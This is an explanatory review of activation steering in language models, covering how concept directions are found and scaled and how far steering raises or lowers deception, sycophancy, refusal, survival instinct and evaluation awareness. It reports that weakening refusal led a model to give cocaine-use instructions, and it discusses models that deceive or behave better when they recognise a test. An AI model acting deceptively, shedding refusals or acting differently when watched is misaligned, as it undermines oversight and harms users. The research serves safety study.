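# Measuring how far steering can raise or lower safety-relevant concepts in language models

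## Probes, steering and the definition of a steering range

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes thousands of intermediate numbers. Some patterns in those numbers track concepts that matter for safety, such as whether a reply is deceptive, whether it flatters the user by agreeing with a mistake (sycophancy), or whether the model is about to refuse a request. Steering means changing these numbers while the model runs to make a concept stronger or weaker in the output, without changing the model's weights, which are set during training. The steering range is how far steering moves the behaviour up and down from its unsteered level.

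Developers who hope to reduce a model's deception through steering need to measure its steering range to know how far they can reduce it. The same measurement shows how far someone else could increase it. Most results so far come from open models of about 2 to 70 billion parameters, because steering requires access to a model's internals, which a chat window does not provide.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

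Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running sum is the residual stream, as Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, lay it out. In the notation of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), with h_l for the vector that enters layer l:

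h_(l+1) = h_l + a_l + m_l

The term a_l comes from the layer's attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and m_l comes from a module that works on one token at a time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta often used in this literature, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities.

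Each layer adds to a running sum, so a vector inserted at a middle layer persists to the output and also changes what later layers add. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered output as the original activation, plus the inserted vector, plus a remainder for those later changes. The remainder can't be worked out from the inserted vector alone, so the steering range has to be measured by experiment.

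### From contrasting examples to a concept direction

To find a direction for a concept, researchers compare activations on examples where the concept is present ("on") and examples where it is absent ("off"). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) did this for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It used 306 true statements, such as one about Pluto's reclassification as a dwarf planet, with the last five words of each removed. The model processed each truncated statement twice, once instructed to be an honest assistant and once instructed to be a deceptive one. Bajwa and Poesio read activations only over the statement, which is identical in both versions, so the comparison could not simply detect the word "deceptive".

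The simplest direction is the difference of means:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation over the on examples and μ⁻ the average over the off examples. With matched pairs, whatever the two members share cancels out.

Logistic regression is another way to find a concept direction. It fits a classifier p = sigmoid(θ·x), where x is an activation, θ·x is a dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors) and the sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ until p is high for on examples and low for off examples. The fitted classifier is called a probe, and θ, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes, can be used as a concept direction. The difference of means, v, can also serve as a probe, with v·x as its score.

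The difference of means and the logistic regression weights can point in different directions. Suppose the class means differ by 2 in each of two coordinates, but within each class the first coordinate is very noisy and the second hardly varies. The difference of means is (2, 2), which weights both coordinates equally, while logistic regression puts almost all its weight on the second because that coordinate separates the classes more reliably.

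The usual metric for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen on example higher than a randomly chosen off example, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. If three on examples score 9, 6 and 4 and three off examples score 5, 2 and 1, eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.89. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it.

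AUROC depends heavily on the test examples. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes reached 1.000 on held-out statements built like the training ones, but the best of the five reached only 0.706 on role-play scenarios in which a character has a motive to lie. Even a perfect AUROC shows only that the concept can be read from the activations. A steering experiment is needed to test whether the model uses that information.

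A direction that detects a concept well can still steer it poorly. Bajwa and Poesio tested this with high-stakes awareness (whether a conversation could have serious real-world consequences) on real conversations unlike the training data. The logistic direction detected better, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.737 for the difference of means. But when they used the same directions to steer at equal calibrated strength, the difference of means shifted the model's yes-or-no verdicts about four times as far. They found the same pattern for deception and the reverse for sycophancy. They suspect that their sycophancy data contributed to the reversal, because the word that indicated sycophancy came at the end of each reply and averaging over the whole reply diluted its signal.

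### The push and its units

Steering is one line of arithmetic:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the activation at a chosen layer and token, v is the concept direction and α is the steering coefficient. A positive α pushes towards the concept, a negative α pushes away from it, and α = 0 has no effect. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Llama 2 7B was asked whether people should eat only dessert. With a sycophancy direction added at α = 2, the model's answer called this a great idea, and at α = −2 its answer mentioned sugar and calories.

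A coefficient of 2 means very little by itself, because the strength of the push also depends on the length of v and the length (norm) of the activation it is added to. A vector of length 10 is a 20% push where activations have length 50 and a 5% push where they have length 200. Activations do get longer in later layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 over the layers analysed in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a rough reason. If each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1, the sum has an expected squared length of L, so its typical length is about √L. Later layers then have to add longer vectors to have any effect, which makes the activations grow further.

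Raw steering coefficients can differ greatly between models. One protocol in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used coefficients of 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model, mainly because the two sets of directions follow different scaling conventions.

Ignoring this can produce a false finding. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with a raw coefficient at a fixed setting, and steerability seemed to rise steadily with model size. But the length of the raw direction ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. When they set the push as a fraction of activation length and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, steering still worked in every model, but the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling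 of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). This trend is not statistically significant, though the interval does not rule out a moderate one.

One remedy is to measure steering strength in class gaps, where one gap is the distance between the mean on and off activations. Bajwa and Poesio scale each direction so that α = +1 moves the mean off activation to the mean on activation. The difference-of-means vector v already has this scale, since μ⁻ + v = μ⁺. A logistic direction does not run from one mean to the other, so steering along it can match the on mean only in the component along that direction. For a unit vector u, this takes a step of u·(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

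The other remedy is to state the push relative to the typical activation norm. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines

η = |α| ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector and r is the average length of unsteered activations at that layer. An η of 0.2 is a push one fifth as long as a typical activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a variant that scales the push to each token's own activation. Practice is not uniform, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps absolute length for comparing layers within a model and the relative measure for comparing models.

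The ratio between the class gap and the activation's length varies by model. On Wu and colleagues' figures, two class gaps would be about a quarter of the activation's length in one Qwen3 model and over half of it in another. Readers have less to guess when a paper reports the size of a push in both units, though pushes of equal size in either unit may not have equal effects.

### The response curve, the range and the headroom

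Let B(α) be the measured behaviour at coefficient α, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. Plotted against α it gives the response curve, and B(0) is the baseline. The steering range is then two numbers:

upward range = max B(α) − B(0)

downward range = B(0) − min B(α)

The maximum and minimum cover all the coefficients tested, including zero, so neither number can be negative. Headroom is the distance from the baseline to the top of the scale for upward steering, and to the bottom for downward steering.

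If a model gives sycophantic answers to 30% of a set of prompts, and steering can raise that rate to 80% or lower it to 5%, the upward range is 50 percentage points, twice the downward range of 25. The baseline leaves 70 points of headroom for an increase and 30 for a decrease. Upward steering therefore covers 71% of its headroom and downward steering covers 83%, so downward steering is stronger by this measure.

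Both versions are worth reporting. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) describes models that were already highly corrigible, which roughly means willing to accept correction or modification. Steering moved them strongly towards incorrigibility and much less the other way. When the baseline is at the bottom of the scale, a floor effect hides any reduction.

The definition uses the highest and lowest points of the curve because its end may be neither. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how often the concept appears in generated text and found mostly S-shaped curves. Wu and colleagues measured a contrast between token probabilities and found a curve that rises, peaks at low to moderate strength and then falls. At very large coefficients the added vector dominates the sum, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output stops depending on the prompt.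 Text quality usually suffers well before that, so some researchers report only a usable range, the part they can reach within a stated limit on damage.

An older summary of the same plot is its slope. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) called the plot a propensity curve and fitted a straight line to its values at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. A slope measures how fast a behaviour changes with the coefficient, while a range measures how far it can change. For example, a behaviour that jumps from 30% to 50% at the first small push and then stalls has a steeper early slope but a shorter range than one that climbs slowly from 30% to 90%. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) objects to ratios of slopes for related reasons: they vary with the dose and break down once a curve reaches a ceiling. Any average also hides the prompts on which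 steering backfires, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) counts separately.

### Three instruments for measuring B

Using a probe score takes the least compute of any way to measure points along the curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reads a linear classifier's probability from the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct while steering is on, and *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) tracks a probe's dot product during lottery and ultimatum games. If the probe reads activations exactly where the steering vector is added, its score θ·x changes by exactly α(θ·v) for every prompt, so the change doesn't measure how the model responds. A probe at a later layer at least reflects how the model's own computation processed the added vector. A raw dot product also has no upper or lower bound, so headroom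 is undefined for it.

The probability of a fixed answer comes closer to behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues pose questions with two options, one of which shows the behaviour, and record the probability of that option. Bajwa and Poesio instead ask the model whether a transcript shows the behaviour, and take PD = P(YES) − P(NO). They then report

NIE = (PD_steered − PD_off) / (PD_on − PD_off)

for "normalised indirect effect". It is 0 if steering an off transcript changed nothing and 1 if it moved the answer all the way to the usual answer for on transcripts. It can exceed 1. No text is generated in either set-up, so both are quick and repeatable, and both stop short of showing what the model would write.

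Researchers let the steered model write and have a second language model, the judge, score its replies. Bajwa and Poesio had Claude Haiku 4.5 score 24 replies per setting on a scale from 1 to 10. Raj used GPT-5.6 Sol with a scale from 0 to 4, without telling it which replies came from a steered model. Neither study checked its judge against human raters. Different instruments can disagree about the same intervention, so a steering range means little unless it is reported with the instrument used to measure it.

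The table applies the definitions to published averages; the ranges and shares follow by subtraction and division.

| Behaviour and model | Instrument | Lowest / baseline / highest | Range up (share of headroom) | Range down (share of headroom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes awareness, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Bajwa and Poesio) | Judge, 1–10 | 2.46 / 4.08 / 7.54 | 3.46 (58%) | 1.62 (53%) |
| Sycophancy, four models of 7–8 billion parameters (Raj) | Judge, 0–4 | 1.35 / 2.29 / 2.77 | 0.48 (28%) | 0.94 (41%) |
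| Survival instinct, Llama 2 13B Chat (Panickssery and colleagues) | Answer probability | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 0.28 (43%) | 0.07 (20%) |
| Refusal, Llama 2 13B Chat (Panickssery and colleagues) | Answer probability | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.08 (36%) | 0.22 (28%) |
| Sycophancy, Llama 2 13B Chat (Panickssery and colleagues) | Answer probability | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.63 | 0 (0%) | 0.07 (11%) |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Raj restricted the coefficients to keep benchmark losses within 3 percentage points, so that row is a usable range. It is averaged over the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 7B. The Llama 2 13B rows use only three coefficients (−1, 0 and +1), and a wider sweep might have found a larger range. The last row is zero because, at those settings, adding the sycophancy direction slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic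 answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

### History

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), applying them to image-recognition networks. In 2023, Li and colleagues used probes to find attention heads that tracked truthfulness, then shifted those heads' outputs along a truthful direction, measuring the shift in standard deviations. This inference-time intervention raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a benchmark of common misconceptions. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which takes its direction from a single pair of prompts. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs instead and called the method contrastive activation addition.

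## The view that concept directions give two-way control

Some researchers think they can use a concept direction to either raise or lower a concept in a language model. They expect the same method to work for almost any concept that someone can put into words.

The early contrastive work tested this idea on a few behaviours. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) set out a more general method. The version published in *Science* in February 2026, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, applied it to 512 concepts.

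### How a recursive feature machine finds a direction

Logistic regression assumes that a flat boundary separates the on examples from the off examples. A recursive feature machine (RFM) allows a curved boundary during training, then extracts a single direction.

The algorithm starts from labelled prompts. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones for the concept "conspiracy theorist". The researchers record the activation x_i at the last token of prompt i at each layer, with a label y_i of 1 or 0. The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

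Step 1 fits a predictor that compares a new activation z with every training example:

f(z) = Σ β_i K(z, x_i)

K(z, x) = exp(−d(z, x) / b), with d(z, x) = √((z − x)ᵀ M (z − x))

K is a similarity score that falls as the distance d grows, and the bandwidth b sets how quickly it falls. The matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance. M starts as the identity matrix, so d is at first the ordinary straight-line distance. The algorithm solves for the weights β_i that make f reproduce the labels.

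Step 2 works out which directions the predictor is sensitive to. The gradient ∇f(x_i) is a vector recording how fast the prediction changes as each entry of the activation changes. The new M is the average, over all n training examples, of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

Suppose activations had only two entries, and two training examples gave gradients of (3, 1) and (3, −1). The new M would have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the next round, a difference of 1 in the first entry would count as a distance of 3, while the same difference in the second entry would still count as 1, so the predictor would be more sensitive to the first entry.

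After several rounds, the concept direction is the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the predictions are most sensitive overall. In the example it is (1, 0). An eigenvector has no inherent sign, so researchers need the labels to decide which way along it corresponds to more of the concept.

Beaglehole and colleagues steer a model by adding each layer's own direction to every token at that layer, scaled by a coefficient they choose for each concept and model. They can also add several directions at once, which they did to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. For concepts that come in degrees, such as how favourable a product review is, they learn the direction from graded examples, which suit graded control better than an on-off contrast does. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*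 (2026) reports that the whole process takes under a minute on one A100 graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training samples.

The curved boundary helps more on some tasks than on others. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Beaglehole and colleagues detected hallucinated answers on the HaluEval benchmark with 93.8% accuracy by combining RFM readings from all layers, and with 93.5% accuracy by combining logistic regression readings in the same way. The gap was wider when they used directions learned from question answering to detect hallucinations more generally, where the best single layer scored 82.0% with an RFM and 71.0% with logistic regression.

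People who hold this view would like one direction to both read and change a concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives them some support. Across 11 tasks, RFM directions worked well for both purposes, whereas directions learned by fine-tuning were mainly good for steering. But this doesn't hold for every method. Bajwa and Poesio found that for deception and high-stakes awareness, the better detector was less effective for steering.

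### The 512 concepts and what the success rate measures

The concepts fall into five classes of roughly 100 each: fears (for example, of marriage, insects or buttons), moods, fields of expertise, personas such as Ada Lovelace, and attachment to a place such as Boston or Kuala Lumpur. The team used open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, and reported that steering also worked in Chinese and Hindi.

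A concept counts as successfully steered if the model's responses express it. The benchmark therefore measures the percentage of concepts successfully steered, not a steering range. It also mainly tests upward steering, because a model's ordinary replies don't express concepts such as a fear of buttons, and steering can't reduce what is already absent.

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) showed how much the success rate depends on details of the method. Radhakrishnan also led the original study, whose settings steered 49.3% of the concepts on Llama-3.1-8B. The follow-up's method steered about 95% of the same concepts under the same evaluation procedure.

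Much of the gain came from reading the activation at a different token. Every training prompt ends with the same four tokens from the chat template: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a new line. The original study read activations at the closing marker. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead choose a token for each layer. Half of their training prompts begin with a prefix that introduces the concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. At each layer, they choose whichever of the four tokens draws most heavily on the prefix's tokens in the attention module.

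| Concept class | Closing marker (original setting) | Opening marker | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Attachment to a place | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| Fields of expertise | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
| Average of the classes | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |

Two other changes account for the rest of the improvement. A prefix brings out the concept more strongly in some prompts than in others, so Davarmanesh and colleagues trained the predictor on the amount of attention paid to the prefix instead of a yes-or-no label. They also steered only the layers where that attention was significantly high.

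Reading the activation two tokens earlier, with no change to the model, raised the success rate for fears from about one in ten to about three in four. When steering fails, then, the researchers may have a poor direction, and a measured range is better read as what one method achieved than as the limit of what the model will do. This supports the view that directions give two-way control, because most of the concepts that had seemed unsteerable turned out to be steerable. It also means that a developer who measures a small upward range for deception could be wrong to conclude that nobody could raise it further.

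### Whether larger models are easier to steer

The *Science* paper reports that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". If that continues, steering should become more useful as models improve. But the comparison covers only three Llama models, too few to separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size. The follow-up further weakens the case for this trend, because a better method steers about 95% of the concepts in an 8-billion-parameter model, which leaves larger models little room to do better on this benchmark. Davarmanesh and colleagues did find that their method improved on earlier ones in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

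Other evidence on model size is mixed. Wu, Zhao and Chen found no statistically significant trend across Qwen3 models once they set steering strength relative to activation length. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an online essay, argues that the trend could reverse. Its main evidence is steering recovery in Llama 3.3 70B, where the steered model gets back on track partway through its answer. The author compares this with evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is in a test), which went from first signs to a major concern in about a year and a half, and calls for experiments on resistance in larger models. Those experiments seem to me worth prioritizing, but recovery in one model is weak evidence for predicting a reversal.

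### Moving honesty and refusal

Refusal is closer than fears or moods to what a safety team wants to control, and steering has a large effect on it. UC San Diego reports that a model gave instructions for using cocaine when researchers weakened its refusal. This steers a safety behaviour downward, which is the direction that benefits an attacker.

*When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) describes steering vectors that reliably induce or suppress strategic deception in reasoning models. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that steering Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with a single honesty direction raised its honesty score on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, from 53.6% to 81.2%. That is a gain of 27.6 percentage points, or 59% of the headroom. In a version of the model with emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning),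 the same direction raised the score from 46.2% to 79.4%, which is 62% of the headroom.

The experimenters extracted the direction only once, from the aligned model. It still worked on four unrelated sources of dishonesty, which suggests that it captures something more general than one set of training examples. They also replicated the work on Qwen3.6-27B. But these figures are all for making a model more honest. To measure how far the direction can lower honesty, someone would have to apply it with a negative coefficient on the same questions.

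### Steerling-8B, a model with concept directions built in

The methods described so far all estimate a direction after training, and the follow-up on the 512 concepts shows how wrong an estimate can be. Guide Labs, an AI company, tries to avoid this by training a model that already has a direction for each concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, Steerling-8B. Guide Labs made all the measurements of Steerling-8B reported here.

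Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions in a block of text instead of always writing the next token. Guide Labs labelled its training text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The company also placed a concept module between the main network and the output. This module splits the model's internal vector into a part built from known concepts, a part built from additional concepts learned by the model, and a remainder. The output scores are a linear function of that vector, so each concept's contribution to each token's score can be calculated exactly.

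To amplify a concept, the model adds its direction at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. With e for the concept's direction scaled to length 1, and W_y for the output weights of token y, the strength is:

γ = τ / max_y (e · W_y)

The denominator is the largest increase that one unit of the direction can directly cause in any token's score. Dividing by it gives every concept the same maximum direct effect, τ. If one unit raises the most affected token's score by 0.5 for one concept and by 2 for another, a target of τ = 10 gives strengths of 20 and 5. The size of a push can also be stated in class gaps or fractions of activation length, but this measure has the advantage of being tied to the output. It is only approximate in practice because the model adds the vector at several layers and later layers respond to it.

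In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested amplification for Guide Labs on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scored the outputs. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the quality score fell 16%, from 1.633 to 1.371. The harmonic mean of the two scores was 0.997, but a perfect result would be higher than 1 because the quality scale goes above 1. If both scales end at 2, amplification achieved about 39% of the possible increase in the concept score.

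Suppression needs extra machinery. Subtracting a concept's direction lowers the scores of tokens that point the same way, as intended, but it also raises the scores of tokens that point the opposite way. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" went up. They fixed this with a gate:

new score of token v = old score − s · max(0, e · W_v)

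Here s is the suppression strength. The gate lowers the scores of tokens aligned with the concept and leaves other tokens' scores unchanged. Steerling-8B combines this gate with a negative push on the internal vector, so even in a model designed for steering, turning a concept down takes more than changing the sign of the push.

The evidence for suppression is also weaker. Nguyen's post illustrates suppression with a prompt about a landlord who keeps a deposit, but its systematic test covers only amplification. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply fell from 80% to 29%. The company says this was better than the result it got by fine-tuning a LLaMA-8B base model on 10,000 corrective examples.

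That result mixes suppression with another technique, in which the developers copy the concept pattern of the reply "I cannot help with that" onto a harmful prompt. The post's text attributes the drop to the combination, but a caption reports the same drop for both approaches, so it's hard to tell what suppression does alone. Copying the refusal pattern onto prompts would presumably make the model refuse harmless requests too, so a fair test would need to measure how often that happens. The fine-tuned comparison model also differs from Steerling-8B in more than its safety training.

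### Holding a concept within its normal range

A fixed push applies equally to a reply that is already fine and to one that is going wrong. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) proposes activation capping as an alternative. The axis is a direction associated with a chat model's default assistant persona, and capping keeps the model's position along it within the normal range. For a direction u of length 1 and a lower limit m, the rule is:

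x′ = x + max(0, m − x·u) u

If the lower limit is 3, the rule leaves an activation with a projection x·u of 5 unchanged. If the projection is 1, the rule adds 2 to raise it to the limit. Adding 2 to every projection would change both activations, raising the first projection to 7.

Capping offers less control than steering but interferes less with the model. It has no coefficient to sweep, so a response curve would have to plot behaviour against the limit m instead. Capping may suit a developer who only wants to prevent a bad drift, but it doesn't measure how far someone else could push the model the other way.

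### Turning down evaluation awareness

Developers can also use downward steering to check their safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models), including the one for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic inhibits internal representations of evaluation awareness and measures the model's behaviour again.

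If misbehaviour rises after steering against the model's recognition of the test, the original low rate probably depended in part on that recognition. If it stays the same, either the model behaves well whether or not it recognises the test, or the steering failed to remove the recognition. Misbehaviour can also rise because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. Comparing the result with steering along random directions of the same length helps to rule this out.

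This use matters for the dial view because it involves a closed commercial model. Beaglehole and colleagues could not test their method on models such as Claude, but a developer has full access to its own. It also shows that steering can be useful without being a permanent safeguard, because the developer only needs it to work during the test.

### The objection that prompting works better

If someone wants a model to be more honest or more formal, they can ask for that in the prompt. Prompting needs no access to activations, and in several comparisons it has changed behaviour more than steering has.

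The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (2025). It starts from written descriptions of concepts, generates training and test examples for them with a language model, and has a judge score long replies. On Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, prompting steered better than all the other methods, including fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into many features without concept labels, were among the least effective. These early results come from small models and predate the improved extraction methods above.

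Two smaller tests gave similar results. *Mind the Coherence Gap* evaluated Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into a set of feature changes, using ten requests with 30 prompts each on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Prompting was about the best option overall, while Auto Steer changed behaviour less and made the text less coherent. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct obsessed with the Eiffel Tower by steering features. Even after careful tuning, steering worked less well than an instruction in the system prompt.

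Both of those tests steered with features from sparse autoencoders, so they are weaker evidence about directions learned from labelled examples. The jump from 49.3% to about 95% on the 512 concepts suggests that older comparisons may have underestimated steering. Showing that the newer methods beat prompting would still require a direct comparison, with equal effort spent tuning each.

A better reply in favour of steering is that prompts and steering fail in different situations. Prompting works when the model is inclined to comply and nothing else in the conversation conflicts with the request. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover tested prompts that do conflict with a request for honesty, because they put the model under pressure to hide a problem and explicitly told it to do so. Without steering, at most 7% of replies were honest. With an added instruction to answer honestly, between 1% and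 11% were. With steering against deception, between 77% and 99% were honest across four runs, one of them on a model with 4 billion parameters, and the replies stayed coherent.

This source is a personal newsletter, and its set-up favours steering because the honesty instruction has to compete with a forceful order to conceal. Such conflicts are still a realistic worry, since a developer's system prompt competes with whatever users and documents add later. Steering isn't part of the prompt text, so it doesn't compete in the same way.

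Radhakrishnan made the broader claim to MIT News that models contain concepts that are "not all actively exposed", and that his team's method can activate them in ways that prompting cannot. Evaluation awareness is a plausible example. Telling a model that it is not in a test may well make it more suspicious, whereas steering can target the suspicion without mentioning it.

If a prompt makes a model more deceptive than the strongest steering does, the top of the steering range is not the worst case. Experiments that measure a steering range should therefore test such prompts with and without steering, and score all the outputs with the same judge.

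## The view that damage to the model sets the usable range

Some researchers think that nobody can say how far steering moves a concept until they state how much damage to the model they will accept. Strong enough steering always changes the output, but past some point the changes include wrong answers, broken sentences and replies that never end. The usable range includes only the settings that keep this damage within the chosen limit.

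The acceptable amount of damage depends on who is steering and why. A developer who turns down deception in a product needs the model to stay good at everything else, and might accept a loss of one percentage point on standard benchmarks. A developer who turns down evaluation awareness during a single test can accept more. Someone who wants a deceptive model may not care if it gets worse at maths, so a limit that suits a product developer will understate how far that person could steer it.

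### Choosing a setting under a loss budget

Raj turned this position into a procedure and ran it on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The procedure was applied to seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, myopic reward (preferring an immediate reward to a longer-term one) and coordination with other AI systems. Each question has two options, and the behaviour score B is the average probability of the option that shows the behaviour.

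The procedure first splits each behaviour's questions into one set to build the concept direction, one to choose the settings and one for the final test. Sycophancy had 900, 300 and 300 questions, while corrigibility had only 204, 68 and 68.

To choose a layer, Raj first steered each one in turn at coefficients of −1 and +1 and found the layer with the largest difference in B. Raj then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at that layer and its neighbours, nine layers in all, and chose the layer with the largest sum of upward and downward gains. That sum is roughly the full width of the steering range, so the choice takes no account of damage. The chosen layers were 11 to 16 in the three 32-layer models and 17 to 19 in Qwen, which has 28 layers.

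Damage comes in with the choice of coefficient. The procedure protects three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a text). For benchmark k, let ΔA_k(α) be the change in accuracy at coefficient α, and let L_k(α) be the lower 95% confidence bound on that change. The capability margin is the worst of the three bounds:

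C(α) = min_k L_k(α)

A coefficient is feasible at a loss budget ε if

C(α) ≥ −ε

Raj chooses the feasible coefficient with the largest gain in the wanted direction. Zero is always feasible, so the result can be no steering. Repeating the choice with capability loss limited to 1, 3 and 5 percentage points gives a behaviour–capability frontier, which shows the largest gain available at each limit.

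Suppose a coefficient of 1.5 lowers the score on MMLU by 0.5 points and on ARC-Challenge by 1 point, and leaves HellaSwag unchanged. The lower bounds on these changes are −1.8, −2.6 and −1.2 points. The margin is the lowest of these bounds, −2.6, so the coefficient is feasible at a budget of 3 points but not at 1 point, even though no measured loss exceeds 1 point.

The lower bound makes a budget of 1 point very strict. Suppose steering turns 45 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right on a benchmark of 1,500 questions. Accuracy has not changed, but the lower bound on the change is slightly more than 1 point below zero, so the coefficient fails.

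### Testing the frozen setting

Raj then freezes the layer and coefficient and tests them on new questions. A setting passes if the lower confidence bound on its behavioural gain is above zero and all three benchmarks stay within the budget. If it fails, Raj does not choose another. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 attempts at each budget.

| Loss budget | Attempts that chose a nonzero coefficient | Survived both tests | Survival rate | Share of all 56 attempts |
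|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The survival rate excludes attempts where the chosen setting was zero, which makes the strictest budget, 1 point, look better than it is. Only 9 of 56 attempts at that budget ended in a confirmed setting.

Averaged over the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the behavioural gain was almost the same on the new questions (12.4 percentage points) as on those used to choose the settings (12.5). At the 1-point budget, most failures came from capability loss. Of the 24 settings, 23 kept their behavioural gain but only 9 stayed within the budget.

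Chance probably explains part of the low survival rate at 1 point. The procedure picks the strongest coefficient within the limit, which tends to lie close to it, so small differences between two sets of benchmark questions can push the coefficient over. Raj also warns that the low rate may come from the cautious bounds. The 37.5% is therefore weak evidence that steering usually lowers accuracy by more than a point.

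The frontier may also understate the usable range. The coefficients go up in steps of 0.5, so the procedure never tests values between steps that would have fitted the budget. It would also discard a layer with a slightly weaker effect before checking the benchmarks, even though steering at that layer might do much less damage.

Differences between the models are hard to interpret because the counts are small. Mistral did best at 1 point, where 4 of its 5 nonzero settings survived, and worst at 3 points, where 8 of 14 survived. At 3 points, 12 of Qwen's 14 survived.

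To check that the gains came from the concept and not from disturbance in general, Raj compared each setting with three kinds of control direction, 20 of each: random directions of the same length, directions made from the same examples with the on and off labels shuffled, and random directions at whatever strength disrupted unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. All three kinds produced average gains below half a percentage point, compared with 12.4 points for the real directions.

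The real direction beat at least 97.5% of its random controls in 96% of settings. It did the same in 84% of settings against controls matched on disruption, and in 72% against controls made with shuffled labels. Llama 3.1 had the weakest result, with 53% against shuffled labels. Shuffled labels can match the real ones by chance and leave some of the concept in, so those controls vary more.

### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

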